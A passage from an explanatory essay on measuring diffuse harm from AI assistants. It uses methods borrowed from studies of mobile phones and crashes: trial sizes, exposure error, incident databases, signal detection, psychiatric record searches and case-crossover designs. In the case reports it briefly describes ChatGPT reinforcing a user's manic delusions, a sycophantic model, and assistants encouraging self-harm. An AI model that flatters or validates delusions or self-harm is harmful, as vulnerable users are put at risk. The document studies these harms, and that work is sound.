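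Drift is the larger problem. If new prescribing habits or a change in hospital coding can move the total by 4% in a year, they can add or remove 288 events. The harm would also probably build up gradually. Spread over three years of growing use, it would add 72 events a year, less than the chance variation alone. Studying a bigger country would not help much, because a 4% drift would grow in proportion to the harm.

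The harm is much easier to detect if records show who used the assistant. Without the assistant, the 6 million users would have had 720 events, and with it they have 936. A count of 936 typically varies by about 31 by chance, so the excess of 216 is about seven times the random variation. The overall total includes the same 216 extra events, but also 6,480 events among non-users. A national coding change would affect users and non-users alike, so it would largely cancel out of the comparison. Linking each person's use to their outcomes therefore helps far more than counting more people, although it opens the comparison to confounding from other differences between users and non-users.

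### How many people a trial would need

A randomised trial would remove that confounding, but it needs enough events. Suppose researchers assign n people to use the assistant for a year and another n to go without it. They expect 12 events per 100,000 people without the assistant and 15.6 with it. The expected difference in events between the groups is n × 3.6/100,000, and its standard deviation is √(n × 27.6/100,000), because the variances of the two groups add.

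The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, 80 of 100 such trials would find a statistically significant difference. For this the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. An observed gap of 1.96 is enough for significance, and the other 0.84 is a margin for the trials in which chance makes the gap smaller than expected. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.8² × (27.6/100,000) ÷ (3.6/100,000)² ≈ 1.7 million

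The trial needs 1.7 million people in each group to compare about 200 events with about 260. Zhao and colleagues' trial, which asked people to give up assistants, had 625 participants. At a rate of 12 events per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would average one event every thirteen years.

Dilution affects trials as well. If only half of the people assigned to the assistant use it, the difference between the groups shrinks by half and the number of people needed rises to more than 6 million per group. Trials of more common outcomes need far fewer people. If 5% of people would have the outcome in a year anyway, about 3,800 per group would be enough to detect the same 30% increase. This is a good reason to measure common outcomes such as loneliness or a delayed doctor's visit, but researchers then have to show separately that a change in the common outcome leads to more of the rare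 and serious one.

### When the record of exposure is wrong

These calculations assume that researchers know who was exposed. Official records of phone use in crashes were very poor. Kolko points out on the website of PPIC, a Californian research institute, that a driver may hang up after a crash to avoid looking negligent, and that police cannot easily get phone records.

IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched nearly 17,000 crashes in police reports with data from safe-driving apps, which detect a crash and log what the driver's phone was doing. The apps showed phone use in the last 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while police recorded it in under 1%. Both sources recorded the same kind of use in only three crashes. The app data cannot show whether the phone caused the crash, and the figures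 include drivers whose screens were merely unlocked, perhaps for a map. Even so, a ceiling on the harm from phones based on police reports would have been at least seven times too low.

Errors of this kind usually shrink a relative risk if they are equally common among people who later have the event and those who do not. In the country of 60 million, suppose the records miss half of the 6 million users. The 3 million recorded users still have a rate of 15.6 per 100,000. The missed users raise the apparent rate among non-users only from 12 to 12.2, because they are a small part of a large group, and the relative risk falls from 1.30 to 1.28. Now suppose the records also list 5% of non-users as users. These 2.7 million people make up almost half of the recorded users, and the relative risk falls to 1.14. For an uncommon exposure, then, wrongly counting non-users as users lowers the relative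 risk much more than missing some of the users.

The shrinking is only a tendency, and it can fail in several ways, such as when the error differs between people with and without the event. Suppose calls multiply crash risk by 4.3 and 7.8% of drivers are on a call. Phones would then be in use in 27% of crashes. If police recorded the phone in one in seven of these crashes, their reports would show phone use in about 4% of all crashes. A researcher who compared that with the 7.8% seen at the roadside would get an odds ratio of about 0.5 and conclude that phones halve the risk.

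Measurement error can also exaggerate a harm. A family whose son is in hospital after a psychotic episode will read his chat history, while nobody reads the history of a neighbour's son who is well. Interviews with both families would find more assistant use by the son in hospital, even if the two young men had used it equally. Similarly, if a driver calls for help after a crash, an imprecise record of the crash time could place the call before the crash.

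In studies with several levels of use, recording some heavy users as light users makes light use look harmful when only heavy use is. Purely random errors tend to shrink the estimated effect, but only on average over many studies, so a single study can still overestimate it by chance.

### Reading "no significant effect"

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes the value for no effect. An estimate can be non-significant because there is no effect or because the study was too weak to detect one, and only the interval helps a reader tell which.

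Kolko's 16% estimate was not significant. Dividing the ends of its interval by the 10% of drivers on a phone in 2005 gives a rough relative risk between 0.3 and 4.9. Phone use could therefore prevent most crashes, have no effect or raise the risk by the disputed factor of 4.3, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind. Bhargava and Pathania's study of calls around a 9 pm price change also found no significant effect, but its upper limit was 3.0. On their assumptions, this rules out the 4.3 but not a doubled risk.

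A significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the effects differ, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. *Dialing While Fishtailing* (Kolko 2007), an earlier version of Kolko's paper, describes a significant effect in bad weather or on wet roads and "no effect" in good weather or on dry ones. This suggests that phones are dangerous only in the rain, but to show that weather matters, researchers have to test the difference between the estimates. Bhargava and Pathania judge from the published standard errors that this difference is probably not significant.

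Suppose a health ministry finds "no significant change" in poisonings after a tenth of the population begins asking an assistant about medicines. If its interval for the change, with a fair allowance for drift, runs from a 4% fall to a 6% rise, the relative risk for users could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, which is too wide a range to reassure anyone. If half the population used the assistant and the interval ran from a 1% fall to a 1% rise, the relative risk would lie between 0.98 and 1.02, and "no significant change" would be good evidence that any net harm to users is small.

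## Gathering reports, usage records and outcome records

To calculate a relative risk for an assistant, researchers need to know who used it and what later happened to users and non-users. Almost nobody has both kinds of data, and researchers mostly have reports of harm, a few usage figures that companies chose to publish, and hospital notes that happen to mention a chatbot.

### What a collection of reports can show

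One case can be enough to justify an investigation. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. The case suggests a mechanism and a time scale, but the man might have fallen ill anyway. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and it makes people pursue activities intensely, so his heavy use of ChatGPT could have been a symptom.

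A collection of cases can also reveal patterns. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, of which 32.4% mention an earlier mental illness. The reports can't show whether earlier mental illness raises the risk of harm, because they leave out the users who came to no harm. If a third of all chatbot users had such a history, the 32.4% would mean no extra risk.

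Public incident databases have the same gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts over 17,000 incidents in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to collect them from the news, and over 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that such counts mix together how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often a use does harm. If the monthly count doubles, assistants may have become more dangerous, doubled their users, or attracted more news coverage. The databases also favour sudden, dramatic events with coverage in English, so they are poorly suited to detecting diffuse harm.

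### An estimate of harm per use

The same paper tries to separate harm from use in a case study of self-harm. It takes conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimates how often the assistant encourages or fails to discourage them. It therefore counts such a reply as a harm whether or not anyone was injured.

The databases were little help. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database's count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

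The paper then built an estimate from usage figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applied this percentage to all American users of assistants, which it estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million a week in December 2025. OpenAI had also graded its models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide. The paper used these grades to estimate the share of bad replies at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

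| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful replies per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.55 |

Harm rose, but use rose faster, so harm per use fell by nearly half. The paper calls this pattern "mitigating". To allow for error, it assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each usage figure by a factor of 1.5. In a simulation based on those assumptions, the probability of "mitigating" was 58.6%. The probability was 9.8% for "escalating", in which harm per use rises while use grows or holds steady, and 31.6% for no clear classification.

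The fall in harm per use depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grades for its own models, because the number of users largely cancels out when harm is divided by use. The paper applies those grades to every company's assistant, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years and Google had published no comparable figures by May 2026. The grades also come from deliberately difficult conversations. If assistants handle ordinary ones better, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high, though harm per use may still have fallen.

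### Complaints on social media

People post about problems that they would never report to a database, so Rowe and colleagues looked for new AI harms on Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. They first used a language model to find the 1,000 forums where the highest share of posts from May and June 2026 concerned AI harm. They collected 5.7 million posts from these forums, going back to January 2025, dropped any shorter than 50 words and used the model to pick out the 575,000 about AI harm. The model then summarised these posts and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, which it derived from the posts rather than from an expert list. One growing complaint was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion, which an investigator might not have thought to ask about.

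The filter is less complete than the paper's figures suggest. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Fifteen of the kept posts were not about AI harm, and one of the rejected posts was. The paper reports that the filter caught 97% of the true harm posts, but that figure describes a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. In the full collection, the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in fifty of the rejected posts was about AI harm, as in the sample, the filter missed around 100,000 harm posts and caught only about 80%. Both percentages are uncertain because they depend on a single wrongly rejected post.

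The choice of forums also distorts trends. A forum that was full of complaints about AI in early 2025 but had few by mid-2026 would not be among the 1,000. Harm posts in the chosen forums would therefore tend to increase towards mid-2026 even if complaints across Reddit stayed level.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit over-represents young, male, American and highly educated people. They also left out all comments because their data included only some of them. Patients who never suspected the assistant of causing harm would not post about it.

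### Signal detection: borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors and patients tell them about suspected side effects, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Regulators therefore compare the reports with one another, to see whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation would work for complaints about assistants. Here are invented counts for 10,000 reports:

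| | Delusions | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |

The odds that a report concerns delusions are 40 to 960 for assistant A and 100 to 8,900 for the other assistants. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 3.7. To get the 95% confidence interval, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/100 + 1/8,900), and exponentiates the two results, which gives 2.6 to 5.4. A common rule is to investigate if there are at least three reports and the interval's lower limit is above 1.

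The calculation does not require the number of users. If assistant A doubled its users and got twice as many reports of every kind, the whole top row would double and the ratio would still be 3.7. But the ratio compares shares of complaints, so it is not a relative risk. It would be close to 1 if every assistant caused delusions equally often. To detect a harm that all assistants share, the database would need reports about something else, such as search engines.

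Publicity can produce a signal on its own. Suppose that users of assistant A would normally have filed 10 reports of delusions, giving a ratio of 0.9. Newspapers then cover a lawsuit about delusions, and affected users become four times as likely to report them. The 10 reports become 40 and the ratio rises to 3.7, although the assistant is no more dangerous than before. An analyst can recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the coverage, but this excludes genuine cases that were reported because of it. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a billing fault led to 3,040 more complaints about assistant A, the ratio would drop from 3.7 to 0.9, even though the number of delusion reports was still 40.

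Safety monitors also check their data repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and an analyst applies the usual 5% test ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests limit this risk by setting thresholds that account for repeated checks.

The simplest way to test counts as they accumulate is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a group of assistant users normally has 20 emergency admissions for poisoning a month, and the analyst wants to know whether the true rate is 30% higher. After each month, the analyst calculates how many times more probable the counts so far would be at the higher rate than at the normal one. If there have been n admissions in total and E were expected, this likelihood ratio is 1.3ⁿ × e^(−0.3E). To keep false alarms to about 5% and missed harms to about 20%,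 the analyst raises the alarm once the ratio passes 0.80/0.05, or 16, and accepts the normal rate if it falls below 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. Monitoring continues while the ratio is between these limits.

| Month | Admissions so far | Expected so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 51 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 74 | 60 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 103 | 80 | 21 |

The test raises an alarm in the fourth month. It depends on the expected 20 admissions a month, a figure the analyst can't get from complaints alone. If these users were already sicker than average, 20 would be too low, and the test could raise an alarm even if the assistant were harmless.

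### Searching psychiatric records

Hospital notes cover a known group of patients. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the psychiatric services in a Danish region of 1.4 million people. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT" that they got by asking ChatGPT. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two of them read each note independently.

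They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved worsening delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives seven patients in 10,000, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes must have missed some cases, while some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. Worrying notes became more common over time, which Østergaard puts down partly to greater awareness among staff, according to *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study. He believes there are many more cases than these 38, and he may well be right, but the notes don't show how many.

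The OECD's monitor then logged the study itself as an incident in *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), with an explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health. The Danish researchers had said they could not show direct causation. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will count the study's 38 uncertain cases as one established event.

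Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a larger search by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, they classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 1.3 in 10,000. This is about a fifth of the Danish figure. Much of the gap arises because the Danish figure includes more than worsened delusions, which alone account for 2 in 10,000.

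In the Vanderbilt team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters sorted 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. They found that 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. A keyword count would not have separated these groups, so somebody has to read the notes. Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The team suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but the difference may also arise because clinicians ask new patients more questions about what they were doing before they fell ill.

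Growth in ChatGPT use could explain why 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million by December 2025, according to the self-harm case study. By those figures, more than four fifths of all ChatGPT use in the study period came after the release, so about 23 or 24 of the 28 cases would have come after it even if the risk per user had stayed the same.

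South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* outlines a planned search of anonymised records to find out which patients use chatbots and whether use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. The search will depend on what clinicians happened to write down.

### Linking usage to outcomes

A note that a patient "uses ChatGPT" rarely includes the times of conversations, and without them researchers can't tell whether heavy use came before or after the illness. To establish the order, they need record linkage, which joins records about the same person from separate sources. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by psychiatrists in San Francisco and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

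The 1997 study of Toronto drivers is a good model. Drivers who had been in a collision consented to the use of their phone records, and the phone companies supplied the billing records without knowing the date of the collision. Without this blinding, an employee might have searched the calls from that day more carefully than those from other days, or less carefully if the company was worried about its reputation. Bhargava and Pathania note that researchers in the United States lacked such access.

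A linked study of assistants and poisonings could work like this:

1. A hospital asks patients with a recent poisoning, and similar people without one, for permission to use their medical records and the usage records of their assistant accounts.
2. An independent data centre mixes the two groups' account names and asks the company for the times of all their conversations over the past year. The company can't tell who was poisoned or when.
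3. The hospital sends the dates of the poisonings directly to the data centre, which joins the records and replaces names with codes.
4. If the content matters, the people who read the conversations don't know who was poisoned. They see nothing from after the poisoning, since a message about being in hospital would give the answer away.

Asking for consent protects patients but can bias the result. In the invented town of 100,000, the 520 people admitted to hospital included 120 users and 400 non-users, and the odds ratio was 1.2. Suppose that 80% of the admitted users agree to take part, because some of them blame the assistant, while only 60% of everyone else agrees. The sample then has 96 admitted users and 240 admitted non-users, and the odds ratio rises to 1.6. Patients who died can't consent, so a study that includes them needs permission from relatives or a legal exemption.

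Privacy limits what researchers can ask for. The text of a conversation reveals much more than its time and may contain other people's secrets, but researchers can't tell from the time alone whether someone asked about a medicine or a recipe. The company could label each conversation by topic and withhold the text. Researchers would then have to trust the company's labels in a study of harm from its own product, so they would want to check a sample of the labels against text that some participants donate. The records would also be incomplete for people who use several assistants or don't sign in.

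### What companies publish and what the law requires

Companies have mostly published aggregate figures. Besides OpenAI's 0.15%, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek things like emotional support, advice or company. Such figures help estimate exposure, but they don't link individual users to later hospital visits.

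European law may soon give researchers more data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the law has no category for large AI services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

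According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), Article 40(4) of the Act will then let vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, which include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Article 40(12) will give other researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. These data will be of little use for studying diffuse harm, because most conversations are private.

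It is unclear whether vetted researchers will get records of ordinary chats. ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. Enforcement can also be slow. The rules have applied to the social network X since August 2023, but the Commission accepted its plan for giving researchers access to data only in July 2026, as EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. Even with full access to usage records, researchers would need patients' consent or another legal basis to link them to medical records.

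Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 requires such incidents to be reported to national authorities when they involve "high-risk" systems, a category for uses such as hiring and medical devices. This second requirement may not bind anyone yet, because the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, partly to postpone the high-risk rules, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes the package as final. The incident-monitoring paper adds that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. It found even narrower duties in California and, from 2027, New York, where the rules cover only a handful of developers and events such as catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

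None of these laws would reveal much diffuse harm, because they depend on somebody recognising an incident first. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the invented town, the chance that the assistant caused any given user's admission was about one in six. A provider could reasonably decide that none of the 120 admissions among its users met that standard, and the 20 extra admissions would go unreported.

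## Comparing drivers with themselves: the case-crossover studies of phones

A researcher with phone bills and crash dates still needs a comparison for the drivers who crashed. The studies that estimated the risk during a call at about four times normal compared each driver with the same driver at another time. Other drivers are a poor comparison because people who phone at the wheel may also speed, tailgate or spend more hours on the road.

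### How the design works

Malcolm Maclure, an epidemiologist at Harvard, published the case-crossover design in 1991. It came out of research into why heart attacks peak in the morning. Maclure and Mittleman (2000) recall in *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?* that the team could not decide whom to interview for comparison. People tend to refuse interviews on stressful days, so healthy volunteers would have made the patients' days look unusually stressful. The team first thought of comparing morning patients with afternoon patients, then realized they could compare each patient with themselves a day earlier.

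A case-crossover study measures how unusual a person's behavior just before an event was for that person. Researchers compare a hazard window, such as the ten minutes before a crash, with a control window, such as the same ten minutes on the previous day. The estimate comes entirely from discordant pairs, meaning drivers who were on the phone in only one of the two windows. The odds ratio is the number who were on the phone only in the hazard window divided by the number who were on the phone only in the control window.

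Fixed traits cancel out of this ratio. Suppose a driver makes calls in a share q of ten-minute driving periods, has a crash risk of r in a period without a call, and R times that risk in a period with one. The chance of a crash today with a call today and none yesterday is q(1 − q)Rr. The chance of a crash today with a call yesterday and none today is q(1 − q)r. Dividing the first by the second leaves R. A reckless driver who phones often has a high q and a high r, and so contributes more pairs of both kinds than a careful driver, but in the same proportion. Age, eyesight and skill cancel in the same way, so researchers don't have to measure them.

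Comparing drivers with themselves does not remove the effect of passing states such as stress, because these can differ between the two windows. Suppose calls are harmless and a driver is stressed one day in ten. The driver is on the phone in 5% of ten-minute periods on calm days and 20% on stressful days, when the risk of a crash is also three times as high. A quarter of the crashes then happen on stressful days, so 8.75% of hazard windows contain a call, compared with 6.5% of control windows. The odds ratio is 1.4, even though no call caused a crash.

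After a decade of such studies, Maclure and Mittleman concluded that the design works best when the exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. People whose exposure never changes provide no discordant pairs. An effect that lasts too long biases the comparison. If yesterday's drinking leaves a hangover that causes an injury today, the drinking falls in the control window and makes alcohol look safer than it is. Phone calls and crashes meet these conditions about as well as any exposure and outcome do.

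Even then, the ratio is an average over people whose risks may differ greatly. In the heart attack study, risk was 5.9 times as high in the hour after vigorous exercise as at other times, but the ratio was 107 among people who rarely exercised and 2.4 among those who exercised regularly.

Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2020), in *A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design*, worked out the conditions mathematically and found a previously unnoticed bias. Suppose a blood clot makes a heart attack likely for many hours. Someone with a clot who exercised yesterday may well have had the heart attack then, so the people who have one today include too few who exercised yesterday. This pushes the ratio up by making exercise look unusual for them. If exercise were harmless, it would not have removed anyone early, so this bias would disappear. Shahn and colleagues therefore consider the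 design useful for testing whether an exposure has any effect, but urge extra caution about its size. The bias is probably small for phones, since a crash in any given ten minutes is rare even for a bad driver.

### The Toronto study

Redelmeier and Tibshirani applied the method to phones in *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997). They recruited drivers at a collision reporting centre in Toronto, on weekdays between 10 am and 6 pm, from July 1994 to August 1995. The drivers had been in collisions that caused substantial property damage but no injuries. Of the 5,890 drivers they approached, 1,064 said they had a mobile phone, and 742 of those agreed to take part. The researchers found billing records for 699.

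They then had to determine the time of each collision to within a few minutes. They used the driver's statement, the police record and any call to the emergency services, and classed a time as exact if at least two of these sources were available and all of them agreed. Only 231 collisions had an exact time. For the other 468, they used the earliest time on record. This made them less likely to count a call for help after the collision as a call before it, but it risked missing some calls that came before the collision.

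The hazard window was the ten minutes before the collision and the control window was the same ten minutes on the previous day.

| | Phone use in control window | No phone use in control window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone use in hazard window | 13 | 157 | 170 |
| No phone use in hazard window | 24 | 505 | 529 |
| Total | 37 | 662 | 699 |

Of the drivers, 157 had used the phone only before the collision and 24 had used it only on the previous day, a ratio of 6.5 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.9).

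This ratio is too high if some of the drivers were not driving in the control window. Someone who spent those ten minutes at a desk could not have crashed a car, so that window is no evidence of how often the person phones while driving. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35% had not driven during the control window. Redelmeier and Tibshirani assumed in effect that people who were not driving made no calls. The 24 drivers would then have come from only 65% of the control windows, and there would have been about 37 if everyone had been driving. Dividing 157 by that figure, before rounding, gives the published relative risk of 4.3, with an interval from 3.0 to 6.5.

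They repeated the analysis with other control days, such as the previous working day and the same day a week earlier, and got similar results. They also tried using whichever of the three preceding days had the most phone activity. Maclure and Mittleman point out that choosing the busiest day overstates how often people usually phone, which lowered the estimate to about 3. Researchers should exclude times when the driver could not have crashed, but they should keep drives when the driver could not have phoned, because leaving the phone at home is one of the ordinary reasons for not using it.

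### Timing, hands-free phones and stress

Risk was highest for calls made shortly before the collision. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls in the last five minutes and 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before, which was not statistically significant. If a bad day at work had caused both the calls and the crashes, the earlier calls should have shown a raised risk too.

Calls for help made after a collision could be wrongly counted as calls made before it. This was a serious worry because 39% of the drivers phoned the emergency services after the collision, and the typical driver made more calls in the rest of that day than in all of the previous day. But the relative risk was 4.0 for collisions with exact times and 4.5 for the others, so misdating can explain only a little of the increase in risk. The relative risk for incoming calls alone was 3.0, which is useful because drivers do not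 choose when somebody rings them. A stressed driver may still get more calls than usual, for instance from colleagues ringing back.

The result that most affected the debate over phone laws concerned hands-free phones, for which the estimate was higher than for hand-held ones:

| Drivers | Number who used the phone before the collision | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held phone | 129 | 3.9 (2.7 to 6.1) |
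| Hands-free phone | 41 | 5.9 (2.9 to 24.0) |
| Under 25 | 21 | 6.5 (2.2 to no upper limit) |
| 55 or older | 10 | 3.3 (1.5 to no upper limit) |
| Owned a mobile phone for up to 1 year | 51 | 7.8 (3.8 to 32.0) |
| Owned a mobile phone for 6 years or more | 44 | 4.1 (2.3 to 12.0) |
| Had not finished high school | 17 | 9.8 (3.0 to no upper limit) |

Redelmeier and Tibshirani concluded that hands-free phones offered no safety advantage, and suggested that conversation takes up a driver's attention even when both hands are free. They may be right, but the numbers are too small to show it. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals puts the relative risk for hands-free phones anywhere from half to nearly five times that for hand-held ones. Some intervals in the table have no upper limit because the relative risk is calculated by dividing by the number of drivers who had phoned only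 in the control window, which was very small in those groups and could easily have been zero.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani's strongest caveat is that emotional stress may lead people both to phone more and to drive worse, in which case the calls themselves "may do nothing to alter the chances of a collision". They doubted that such temporary states could explain an association this large.

The earlier example of stress partly supports them. Suppose that on one day in ten, stress raises phone use from 2% to 20% of ten-minute periods and also multiplies the risk of a crash by ten. The odds ratio would then be about 3.3 even if calls were harmless. One day in ten is close to the worst case, because stress of the same strength produces a smaller bias when it is rarer or more frequent. A passing state would therefore have to be implausibly strong to produce 4.3 alone, though a weaker one would be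 enough if something else had already inflated the estimate.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani described the relative risk as similar to that of driving at the legal alcohol limit, the comparison journalists liked best. Maclure and Mittleman reply that alcohol is the more important exposure to prevent, because a drink may affect a driver for an hour and a call for a few minutes. The average call in the study lasted 2.3 minutes. Redelmeier and Tibshirani also cautioned against treating their data as proof that phones are harmful and need restricting.

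### The Perth study

Some researchers, including Maclure and Mittleman, questioned whether a pilot survey of other people adequately corrected for time not spent driving. In 2005, McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues asked the drivers themselves about their driving in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*. They recruited people who came to three hospitals in Perth, Western Australia, after a crash, and obtained phone company records for 744 of them. The hazard window was again the ten minutes before the crash, and the three control windows were at the same time of day one day, three days and a week earlier.

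The researchers interviewed the drivers in hospital and kept a control window only if the driver confirmed driving during it. This left 456 drivers with 801 control windows. They also shortened the crash and control windows for anyone who had been driving for less than ten minutes before the crash. Because 63% of the drivers had set out no more than ten minutes before the crash, a fixed window would have included calls made before many of the trips began.

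Phones were in use in 40 of the 456 hazard windows (9%) and 25 of the 801 control windows (3%). Comparing drivers only with their own control windows gave an odds ratio of 4.1 (interval 2.2 to 7.7). Using only the previous day as the control gave 3.7. The published totals for that comparison imply that 22 drivers had used the phone only before the crash and 6 only the day before, so a few different answers about who had been driving could have changed the result substantially.

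To deal with misdated calls, the researchers counted a call as coming after the crash if the driver reported a single call after the crash and the phone company's only record was of a call apparently just before it. Any error from this rule would make phones look safer.

Hands-free phones again showed no clear advantage, with an odds ratio of 3.8 (1.8 to 8.0) compared with 4.9 (1.6 to 15.5) for hand-held ones. The intervals are compatible with a relative risk for hands-free phones anywhere from about a fifth to three times that for hand-held ones. Because Western Australia had banned hand-held phones at the wheel in 2001, the team did not ask injured drivers which kind they had been using. It classified phone use as hands-free if the car contained a hands-free device.

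The two studies' risk estimates, 4.3 and 4.1, are impressively close given that the studies covered different countries and kinds of crash and checked who was driving in different ways. But this agreement is weaker evidence against errors that both studies could share. Both relied on people's memory of whether they were driving in the control window, and neither could rule out that stress led to both the calls and the crashes.

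### How much of the control window people spent driving

In *Driving Consistency Errors Overestimate Crash Risk from Cellular Conversation* (2011), Young argued that this reliance on memory could explain the whole fourfold risk. He was trying to explain why four more recent studies, most of them using cameras in vehicles, had found that conversation carried about the same risk as ordinary driving. He attributed the difference to part-time driving. A person who remembers driving home at about that time yesterday may have been at the wheel for only two of the ten minutes, or for none. Someone who drives home from 5.10 to 5.30 one day and from 5.30 to 5.50 the next will remember driving at the same time on both days, even though the two trips don't overlap.

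Young measured the overlap minute by minute, using GPS records of 240 vehicles in Chicago. On average, a vehicle that was moving at a given minute on the second day had been moving at the same minute on the first day only 14.8% of the time. For 110 of the vehicles, there was no overlap. He then multiplied the Toronto study's uncorrected relative risk of 6.5 by 14.8% instead of 65%. This gave a relative risk of 0.96, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.5, which means calls had no detectable effect.

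The GPS figure measures overlapping minutes better than people's memories do, but it may not fit the Toronto drivers. Young notes that phone owners tend to drive more than other people, and that people who drive more have more overlap from day to day, so his correction may be too large. But the Chicago households each included at least one heavy traveller, which would make their overlap higher than that of average drivers.

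The larger problem is the calls people make when they are not driving. Young assumes that people phone more often when driving than at other times, but his multiplication is correct only if they never phone at other times. Let p be the share of the control window that people spend driving, and let k be their rate of phoning when not driving divided by their rate when driving. The control windows then contain p + (1 − p)k times as many calls as they would if everyone had been driving throughout, so correcting the ratio means multiplying it by roughly that amount. If k is 0, the amount is p, which is the factor Young used. If k is 1, people phone equally often whether or not they are driving, and the ratio needs no correction for time spent not driving.

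| Calling rate outside the car, relative to driving (k) | Corrected relative risk if p is 14.8% | Corrected relative risk if p is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

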